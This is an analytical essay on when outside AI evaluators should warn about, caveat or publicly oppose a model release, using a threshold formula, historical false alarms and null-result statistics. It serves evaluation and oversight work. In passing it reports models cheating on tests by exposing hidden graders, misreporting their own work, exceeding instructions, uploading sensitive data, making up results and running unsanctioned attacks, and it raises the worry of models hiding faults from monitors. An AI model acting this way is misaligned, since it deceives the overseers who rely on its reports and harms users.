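# How much evidence an outside evaluator needs before publicly opposing an AI model release

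## What outside evaluators do before a release, and how they can object

An outside evaluator is a person or organization, private or governmental, that tests an AI model but does not work for the company that built it. The leading AI companies usually invite a few evaluators to examine a new model before its public release. The evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous conduct, such as deceiving the people in charge of the model. They generally have days or weeks to run their tests, and they see only part of what the company knows.

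Outside evaluators sometimes find a sign of danger that they cannot prove. They can then keep quiet, tell the company, publish what they saw, or say publicly that the model should not be released. Being wrong does more harm with some of these choices than with others, so how much evidence evaluators need depends on which one they choose.

### Who does the testing, and who decides

Four organisations do much of this work. METR, a research nonprofit in California, mostly measures how much long and difficult technical work a model can do on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines, roughly, as a model secretly working against its developer to pursue a goal nobody intended. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. OpenAI listed all four as outside testers, along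 with the security firm Pattern Labs, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which uses the two government bodies' older names.

The developer invites the assessor and often offers to pay. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers every outside assessor compensation, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline money. METR takes none from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office, but it accepts large amounts of free model use and so still depends on the companies' goodwill for access. Once a model is public, METR can test it without that goodwill. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that it ran with no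 company involvement.

Outsiders sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, its staff retrained the model as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. Few outsiders could have afforded to run this experiment. OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method, adopted some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. For GPT-5, it had biology experts try scenarios of their own and score how much the model would help a novice. A reviewer who has only read about an experiment knows less about what the model did than one who ran it, and is in a weaker position to object.

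The developer normally makes the release decision. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules on which protections each dangerous ability requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes the usual procedure. Company staff first test whether the model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, such as giving substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits), tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators can contribute evidence at both stages, but they have no vote on the release, and the developer chooses when to involve them and how deep their assessment goes.

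Governments have a little more influence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to. The general launch followed on 9 July, according to Callahan's trade-press analysis, *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. The government was acting under a voluntary early-access scheme, so OpenAI was agreeing to a request rather than complying with a veto.

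### One test, from first access to system card

METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, is typical of this work. METR had an unpaid agreement with Anthropic and ten business days of access through an API, which let it send the model requests and read its answers but not see its inner workings (METR, 2026).

Before a release, an evaluator often receives a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one moment in its training. Training may continue afterwards, so anything the evaluator sees may have changed, for better or worse, by the time the model comes out. For example, Anthropic gave METR an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 while preparing the model. METR (2026) dated its observations 23 September and published them on 9 November.

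Evaluators next decide what to look for. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. These questions are based on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model's ability or behaviour could lead to harm. In this one, AI takes over building AI, each model helps to build a stronger one, and development moves too fast for people to keep it safe. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some people in the field fear that such speed could end in catastrophe.

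METR then gave the model five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A model may fail a task that it could do with a better set-up, so evaluators also need elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to get a model to show its full ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of software that saves a model's progress and retries failed steps. With this software, a model may finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler set-up. An evaluator that tried only the simpler set-up would report that the model lacked the ability.

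Evaluators sometimes rely more on information from the developer than on their own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, three weeks earlier, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with its own tests, again run over ten business days.

For Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the final wording. Anthropic printed that text in its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks at release. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentioned that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, had tested the model before release. METR had stated that it was not checking whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not tried to assess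 the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend. A reader could still easily take the announcement's mention of testing for approval.

### Findings, risk judgements and recommendations

Much of the confusion about what an evaluator has endorsed comes from failing to distinguish between findings, risk judgements and recommendations.

A finding is a statement of what the model did. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, cheated on software tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. On one task, the model added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Evaluators can use logs to determine whether these things happened.

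They are less good at establishing how able the model is. METR wanted to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human needs) at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the affected runs were excluded, with a confidence interval for that last figure of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement, although the cheating itself was a firm finding.

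A risk judgement is a conclusion about what harm a model could do, given what evaluators found about its abilities or habits. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Relying on such evidence is legitimate. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between an evaluation, which is a particular test, and an assessment, which is a broader judgement that can also draw on documents and interviews. But because a risk judgement can rest on more than test results, a critic can accept every result and still reject the judgement.

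METR and Callahan, for example, drew nearly opposite lessons from the cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such open misbehaviour, since the company would then probably catch worse. Callahan concluded that if a model conceals its conduct during tests, a government that relies on tests learns little about how the model will behave afterwards. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to hide them.

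A recommendation, such as "do not release it", requires still more evidence. The evaluator needs some view of the harm a delay would do, whether safeguards or a narrower release would deal with the danger, and whether people can already do the same harm with models on the market. Even if a model helps with an attack, an evaluator may be wrong to oppose its release if three existing models help just as much. METR made no recommendation either way in its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol, and cautioned readers against treating the test as formal oversight.

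### Silence, private warning, published caveat and open dissent

In an invented case, a small nonprofit has eight working days with an early checkpoint of a model called Heron. The nonprofit's threat model is an attack on public utilities. With the safeguards off, Heron gets from a guest account into the control software of a simulated water company in three of twenty runs. Six days before the release, nobody at the nonprofit knows whether a real water company would be as easy to enter, or whether the final version of Heron would refuse to try.

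Silence means telling no one about the concern. The nonprofit hands over the average scores it had agreed to report and leaves the three runs in its notes. This can be the right choice, for example if a second look shows that the simulation had left a password exposed. But if Heron is released and does serious harm, the nonprofit will have missed a danger.

In a private warning, an evaluator states its concern only to the developer. For now, the nonprofit says nothing publicly and sends the developer the logs of the three runs. It asks the developer to repeat the test on the final version with the safeguards on, since the developer has the model and the staff to do that.

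A published caveat states what the tests found or could not settle, without calling for the release to be stopped. The nonprofit writes that Heron got through in three runs out of twenty, and that it could not test the final safeguards. Real caveats like this are common. METR (2026) reported in its summary on Claude Mythos 5 that 38 of its hardest software tasks had not been enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Apollo Research went further with Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) notes that Anthropic's system card disclosed this.

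Open dissent is a public statement that a particular model should not be released as planned. For example, the nonprofit announces that Heron should be withheld, or released only to vetted customers, until someone has repeated the test on the final version. If Heron was safe enough to release, the announcement is a false alarm.

The nonprofit could base any of the four responses on the same three runs. To publish the caveat, it needs a true finding and an honest account of the gaps around it. To dissent openly, it also needs a risk judgement and a recommendation, and it has to believe that the probability of danger is above its evidence threshold, the point at which an objection is worth its downsides. It could also use more than one response. For example, it could warn the company on Monday, publish a caveat if the company does nothing, and leave open dissent as a later option.

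### Thin evidence at the moment of decision

The evidence tends to be thinnest just before a release, when an objection could have the most effect. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which left six days to act on the results. METR's access was apparently the longest documented among recent models in the list by miclchen, which an AI system compiled with human spot checks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators still get days of access rather than weeks.

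Evidence grows quickly after release, because anyone can test the model without an invitation and real incidents come to light. But an objection can change less by then. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, with some disruption to customers who have built on it, but it cannot recall one whose files people have already downloaded.

The developer also holds much of the evidence that an objector lacks. METR could not tell from its test of GPT-5.6 Sol whether training was making OpenAI's models better behaved or merely better at evading the company's monitoring. It thought no ordinary pre-release test could settle this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

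One remedy is for evaluators to start earlier and work inside the AI company. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do harm inside its developer long before its release. Apollo believes tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a first round of embedded evaluations with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo says it is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

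Earlier access to a model does not necessarily make it easier to object publicly. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluators can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive their full findings. If Transluce finds a danger in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can warn the company and the board, but it cannot publish the evidence while the model remains internal.

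## Weighing a false alarm against a missed danger

An evaluator usually has to decide what to say before it knows whether the model is dangerous. It can still work out how much evidence each kind of objection needs. The required evidence decreases with the harm the model could cause and increases with the damage a false alarm would do.

### From costs to a threshold

The calculation uses four quantities. The probability that releasing the model as planned would do serious harm is p, and the harm that a change of plan would avert is H. The probability that speaking up changes the developer's decision is q, and the harm a false alarm would do is C. H and C can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

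If the model is dangerous, an evaluator that speaks averts H with probability q, so its expected gain is p·q·H. If the model is safe, the objection does C worth of damage, for an expected loss of (1−p)·C. Silence scores zero, and its price is the gain the evaluator passed up. Speaking therefore beats silence when

p·q·H > (1−p)·C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + qH)

The right-hand side is the threshold.

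The ordinary rule is to choose the action with the best expected result. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates it with a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The man thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and he would enjoy skating as much as he would hate a soaking, so he should skate. If he hated the soaking five times as much, he should stay off the ice. Jeffrey adds that a choice between two actions depends only on ratios of differences in value. An evaluator therefore needs a rough idea of how many times worse a catastrophe would be than a false alarm, but it doesn't have to put a dollar figure on the catastrophe.

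The formula simplifies C to an average. A mistaken objection delays a release only if the developer listens, but it can hurt the evaluator's reputation either way. The formula also leaves out any harm a correct objection might do.

### A worked case

The nonprofit got Heron, the invented model, into a simulated water company's control software in three of twenty runs. All the numbers in this example are made up, and only the pattern matters. A missed danger would do 1,000 units of harm. A private warning has a 30% chance of changing the release and does 1 unit of harm if it is mistaken, mostly by taking up the developer's staff time. Publishing a caveat as well raises the chance to 40% and the total harm from a mistake to 10 units. Adding open dissent raises the chance to 60% and the total harm to 200 units.

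| Response | q | C | Threshold for going this far | Net value if p = 4% | Net value if p = 30% | Net value if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3% | 11 | 89 | 180 |
| Warning and caveat | 0.4 | 10 | 8% | 6 | 113 | 236 |
| Warning, caveat and open dissent | 0.6 | 200 | 49% | −168 | 40 | 280 |

Each threshold in the table compares a response with the next milder one. The caveat adds 9 units of false-alarm harm and 10 percentage points of influence to the private warning, so its threshold is 9/(9 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 8%. Open dissent adds another 190 units and 20 points, so its threshold is 190/(190 + 0.2 × 1,000), or about 49%.

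Comparing dissent with silence gives a much lower threshold: 200/(200 + 0.6 × 1,000), or 25%. An evaluator who used that threshold would dissent at p = 30% and gain 40 units over silence, but the warning and caveat would have gained 113. Silence is the wrong comparison because the nonprofit could have had 40 of dissent's 60 points of influence from the warning and caveat, with a twentieth of the loss if the alarm was false.

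The exception is a caveat that barely influences anyone, raising q only from 0.30 to 0.31. Such a caveat would not be the best choice at any probability, so the nonprofit should compare dissent directly with the private warning, which gives a threshold of about 40%.

### Which inputs matter most

The threshold is easier to explore in odds. Going one step further is worthwhile when p/(1−p) exceeds the added cost divided by the added influence times H. For open dissent, that is 190/200, or slightly less than even odds. Doubling H or the added influence halves the odds required, as does halving the added cost. The three inputs have equal proportional effects, so the ones that matter most are those an evaluator is most likely to get badly wrong.

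The threshold for open dissent depends heavily on H, and estimates of that harm can differ by factors of ten. If H is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold drops from 49% to 9%. If H is 100, it rises to 90%. The cost of dissent has less effect, at least over a plausible range. Halving it from 200 to 100 lowers the threshold to 31%, and doubling it to 400 raises it to 66%.

The added influence of dissent is easier to overlook. It is the difference between two uncertain guesses, the chance that dissent changes the release and the chance that a caveat does, so a small error in either can change it a lot. Suppose q, the chance that dissent changes the release, is 50% rather than 60%. The added influence falls by half, from 20 points to 10, and the threshold rises to 66%. If q is 45%, the threshold rises to 79%. If dissent persuades no more developers than a caveat does, it is never worth its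 added downsides.

An evaluator therefore needs less evidence to oppose a developer that ignores quieter objections. Suppose a warning and caveat together would change this developer's plan only 10% of the time, while open dissent would still change it 60% of the time. The threshold for dissent then falls to about 28%, because the alternatives to it are less effective.

The case for a private warning is far less sensitive to the assumptions. Its threshold is still only 3% if the warning's downside is ten times as large as assumed, or if the warning is a tenth as effective. The threshold reaches 25% only if both are true.

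An evaluator also doesn't need to know p precisely when it is close to the threshold, because dissenting and stopping at a caveat are worth nearly the same there. Dissenting when p is 45%, slightly below the threshold, loses about 15 units. Large losses come from mistaking an unlikely danger for a very likely one, or the reverse. Dissenting when p is 10% loses about 150 units, and stopping at a caveat when p is 90% loses about 160.

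### What a false alarm costs

The most direct harm from a false alarm is that people wait for a useful model. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 gives some idea of what they would be waiting for. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, the company planned to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, from October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

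OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. In testing, the model was less lazy than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but more deceptive, and it sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

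Scrapping the release hurt OpenAI immediately. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news came a day before the company's developer conference, that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Users still had GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than a month, so during the delay they lost only the difference between the two models.

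The harm averted, H, needs the same correction. It should cover only the extra harm that the new model would do beyond the models people would use in its place. People who went without GPT-6.1 Astra were still using GPT-6 Astra, which had known faults of its own. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. H also shrinks if a rival uses the pause to release something just as dangerous, which Jackson thinks OpenAI's competitors have strong incentives to do.

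Outside scientists mostly approved of the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called it great news but wanted independent oversight of such choices, and Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield asked for government-led regulation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm (p). The experts were therefore praising a decision without knowing p, and nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence whether it was a false alarm.

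Despite this reception, an outside evaluator could still damage its reputation by opposing a release. OpenAI held back its own product at its own expense, which made its stated reasons easier to believe, but Jackson still expected people to dismiss the announcement as hype. The mood was also favourable. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the decision came during a wider push within the industry to slow development. An outsider who stops someone else's release on evidence the developer disputes has neither advantage.

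Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* recounts a better-documented case, from public health, of the damage a false alarm can do to credibility. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. The US government set out to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme, after receiving reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The rate was higher among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the government faced over 4,100 lawsuits and press accusations of incompetence and wasting public money.

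Many of the experts who advised President Ford thought there was little to lose. In effect, they considered H and set C close to zero. One adviser suggested a milder step, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the danger became clearer, but the minutes of the advisory committee record no real discussion of this. A few members reportedly rejected it during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

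Even so, the programme may have been a reasonable bet. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed 33,000 people and cost about $3.9 billion. The vaccination programme and its lawsuits cost roughly $224 million. On money alone, that was worth spending if the chance of a repeat of 1968 was above about 6%, assuming vaccination would have prevented the whole loss. An evaluator can likewise raise a false alarm without making a bad decision, though it will have trouble persuading its critics of that afterwards.

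Lost access is harder to quantify. Even a correct objection can lose an evaluator the developer's goodwill, and with it the chance to find a danger in that developer's next model before release. In the worked case, if lost access adds 20 units to the nonprofit's losses from open dissent, whether or not Heron is dangerous, the threshold rises from 49% to 54%.

An evaluator bears nearly all of the embarrassment and lost business from a false alarm, but very little of the harm from a missed danger, which falls mostly on strangers. If it weighs only the consequences for itself, it will keep quiet too often. Hansen and Tickner describe a similar bias in public agencies. An agency that acknowledges a hazard invites demands to act, and affected industries may accuse it of creating hysteria. To correct for this bias, an evaluator should measure lost access by the harm to the public, meaning the dangers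 that would go unnoticed because nobody else could run the tests.

### Whether evaluators should weigh costs at all

Some scientists would object to an evaluator weighing a false alarm against a missed danger at all. They would want it to report what its tests found and leave out its opinion of the stakes.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can accept a scientific claim without weighing the stakes. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable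 chain reaction.

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor who wants to give it to children needs more confidence in it than a vet who wants to give it to pet monkeys. No single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can serve both, and applying the stricter standard to everyone would be wrong for the monkeys. If the scientist reports the probability, the doctor and the vet can each decide for themselves.

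This is good advice for much of what evaluators publish. A water company planning its defences, a government considering a restricted release and a programmer who wants help with code have different stakes in whether Heron can break into utilities. All three can use a statement that Heron succeeded in three of twenty runs, with an estimate of how likely it is to succeed against a real company, but a bare verdict that it is dangerous would suit at most one of them.

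Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that settling on a probability means accepting the claim that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept claims about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his own view.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises a more practical difficulty. Scientists make choices that affect the final number long before they report it, and the people who rely on the number usually never see those choices. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. The 1990 panel, which the paper industry had requested, settled its disagreements by a majority vote of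 seven experts, and its count led the state of Maine to relax its rules. A pathologist could call every borderline slide harmless, or every one cancer, without simply being mistaken, but the first choice makes dioxin look safer than the second.

AI tests can also produce borderline results. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was far higher if cheating counted as success than if it counted as failure. An evaluator that published only one figure would have made a choice about risk for its readers. METR published both and explained the difference, which is probably as close to Jeffrey's ideal as an evaluator can get.

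The same problem arises in deciding what counts as a finding. The nonprofit could have decided in advance to report a break-in only if Heron succeeded in at least five of twenty runs. This would have reduced the risk of a false alarm but increased the risk of missing a danger. Heron's three successes would have gone unreported. As Douglas says of animal studies, a given test can only trade one error against the other, and reducing both takes a bigger or better test. That was expensive in the rat research, where a two-year study of 200 animals cost about $3 million.

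Jeffrey's advice also doesn't cover the decision to object. He distinguished accepting a hypothesis from choosing an action, and his own rule for choosing actions requires the stakes as well as the probabilities. Open dissent and silence are both actions, and an evaluator must choose between them itself, even if it leaves the release decision to others.

His division of labour also assumes that the person who receives the probability will weigh the right consequences. The doctor in his example presumably cares about the child. But a developer collects most of the revenue from a release and bears only part of any harm, so a 5% chance of disaster may look more acceptable to the company than to everyone else. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to report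 their results. Developers often want to know whether a model is above or below a threshold in their safety framework, and to answer, the evaluator has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

The sensible course is to report findings as Jeffrey recommends, disclose the judgement calls behind them as Douglas would want, and then openly weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed danger when deciding whether to object. The threshold formula helps because evaluators must write down their assumptions to use it, which lets others dispute them, but evaluators still have to choose those assumptions themselves. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can resolve the trade-offs in scientific inquiry. Two honest evaluators could put different values on H and C and reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

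### How often alarms turn out to be false

People who warn about new technologies have a reputation for raising false alarms. If they deserve it, evaluators should start with a low p and expect to be wrong often. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to check whether they do. By searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, they collected 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted against a minor or non-existent risk.

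They then compared each case with the scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

Only four cases qualified as false alarms: the swine flu programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn for fear of a crop disease. In the full list that Hansen and Tickner later published, 28 of the others were real risks, such as acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. The evidence was still unsettled in 32. In 11, someone had raised an alarm but regulators had done nothing. In seven, critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by considering only one disease, and six involved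 a trade-off between risks.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false alarms are no good reason to avoid precaution. Their study shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since 28 of the 88 supposed mistakes were real dangers. Its count of four false alarms is less certain. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. A method that does this will miss false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently but stand by the main finding.

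For an evaluator, the study's definition of a false alarm is a bigger problem than how it sorted the cases. The study counts only mistaken regulations, but an evaluator's mistaken objection can do damage even if no regulator acts on it. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is among the 11 unregulated alarms, so the study doesn't count it as a false alarm, even though large studies found no link and vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell. The study counts four false alarms out of 88, or about 5%. If every unregulated and unsettled alarm also proved unfounded, the share would be 53%.

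An evaluator shouldn't use either percentage, including the 5%, as the rate at which it expects its own warnings to be false alarms. Critics had already picked out the 88 cases as mistakes, so they aren't a sample of all warnings, and they concern chemicals, foods and diseases.

Hansen and Tickner's account is more useful on the harm that mistakes do. Apart from swine flu, the false alarms they confirmed did mainly economic damage, and people suffered less when they had alternatives. Shoppers could do without irradiated food because better hygiene also makes food safer. An evaluator can reduce C in the same way by asking for a narrower restriction than a full stop, such as limiting the release to vetted customers while someone repeats the test.

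### When the possible harm is enormous

As H grows, the threshold C/(C + qH) shrinks towards zero. An evaluator who believes that a model could kill millions of people might conclude that any chance of this justifies publicly opposing its release. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. He calculated that a bet with 1,000 units to win and 1 to lose is worth taking at a probability as low as 0.001.

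The conclusion is right for quiet responses, such as a private warning. If H is 100,000, the threshold for a private warning is about 0.003%, so an evaluator with any concrete sign of such a danger should pass it on.

Open dissent is different, because its cost also grows with H. An evaluator who objects and turns out to be wrong will be less persuasive next time, and if later models could do equally enormous harm, then losing influence over them is enormously costly. Suppose one false alarm reduces the evaluator's chance of changing the decision by ten percentage points for each of the next ten models, and each has a 2% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × 0.02 × H, or 0.02H. With this added to the cost of dissent, the threshold becomes

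(190 + 0.02H) / (190 + 0.02H + 0.2H)

At H = 1,000 the threshold is 51%, hardly different from before. But however large H becomes, it never falls below 0.02/0.22, or about 9%. If each later model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, this minimum rises to 20%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but there is a minimum whenever a false alarm weakens later warnings about dangers of the same size.

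Instead of comparing expected values, an evaluator could choose the action whose worst case is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed this rule, minimax, for cases where the probabilities are unknown. An evaluator who followed it would oppose every model that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, however good its test results. Jeffrey called minimax an unprofitable extreme of caution if applied to every decision, because it amounts to assuming that the worst will happen whatever we choose. He conceded that maximum caution may suit some decisions, but said he could not tell which.

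The possibility of extreme harm doesn't clearly favour dissent. A model that can break into a water company may also help the company find and repair its weak points, and someone could construct a frightening scenario in which either delay or release leads to millions of deaths. If the estimates of harm from release (H) and from delay (C) both rest on such scenarios, their ratio means very little. The probabilities are no more reliable. A ten-day test cannot distinguish a danger of one in a thousand from one of one in a hundred thousand, yet with H at a million, the first is more than enough to justify open dissent under the original formula and the second falls far short. An evaluator with only this evidence has good reason to warn the developer and ask for more testing, but doesn't yet have enough to say publicly that the model should be stopped.

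## What a short test can and cannot show

The threshold formula uses p, the probability that releasing the model as planned would do serious harm. An evaluator has to estimate p mostly from a few days of tests. A short test can raise the estimate sharply if the model does something dangerous, but it can rarely lower the estimate by much.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

If Heron breaks into the simulated water company even once, and the simulation was sound, Heron has that ability. A better-equipped user might get more out of it, so the test shows the minimum Heron can do. If Heron never gets in, it may lack the ability, but the nonprofit may also have written weak prompts, left out a tool that real attackers use, or stopped after an hour when the attack takes a day. In every case the nonprofit gets the same null result, meaning the test found no sign of the danger.

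A better set-up can raise a model's score greatly or only slightly. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its own harness, the software that connects a model to its tasks and tools. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on another benchmark rose only from 88.8 to 91.9 when the model could share the work among several AI agents.

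Repeated attempts help too. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them, so there must have been many tasks that it almost never solved. On such tasks, an evaluator learns little from a fifth attempt and should change the tools or the prompts instead.

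With three weeks or less, outside evaluators usually can't design new methods, build custom tools or re-run failed tests, so they find mostly obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

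Some tests are also too expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a tester named Canal says his team would have to buy information about serious unpublished software flaws to check responsibly whether a model can exploit them. Information about each flaw can cost up to $100,000, and the team would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it.

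Even a null result from a thorough test goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing again after release when a model gains new tools or when outsiders develop better software for running it as an agent, because either can bring out abilities the first test missed.

### The arithmetic of null results

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction r of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The probability that n runs all come out clean is

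(1 − r)^n

A behaviour that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of never appearing in a 300-run test.

The same formula gives the highest rate of misbehavior consistent with a clean test at 95% confidence, which is the rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 gives a rate of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would misbehave about 10,000 times a day.

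| Clean runs | Highest rate still open (95% confidence) | Cases a day at that rate, with a million uses | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 54,000 | 0.0055% | 55 | Over 99.9% |

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks taken from its employees' work. In 0.251% of them, or about 1 in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. OpenAI's examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. An outside evaluator who ran 300 such tasks would have had a 47% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, but at the same rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 2,500 cases a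 day.

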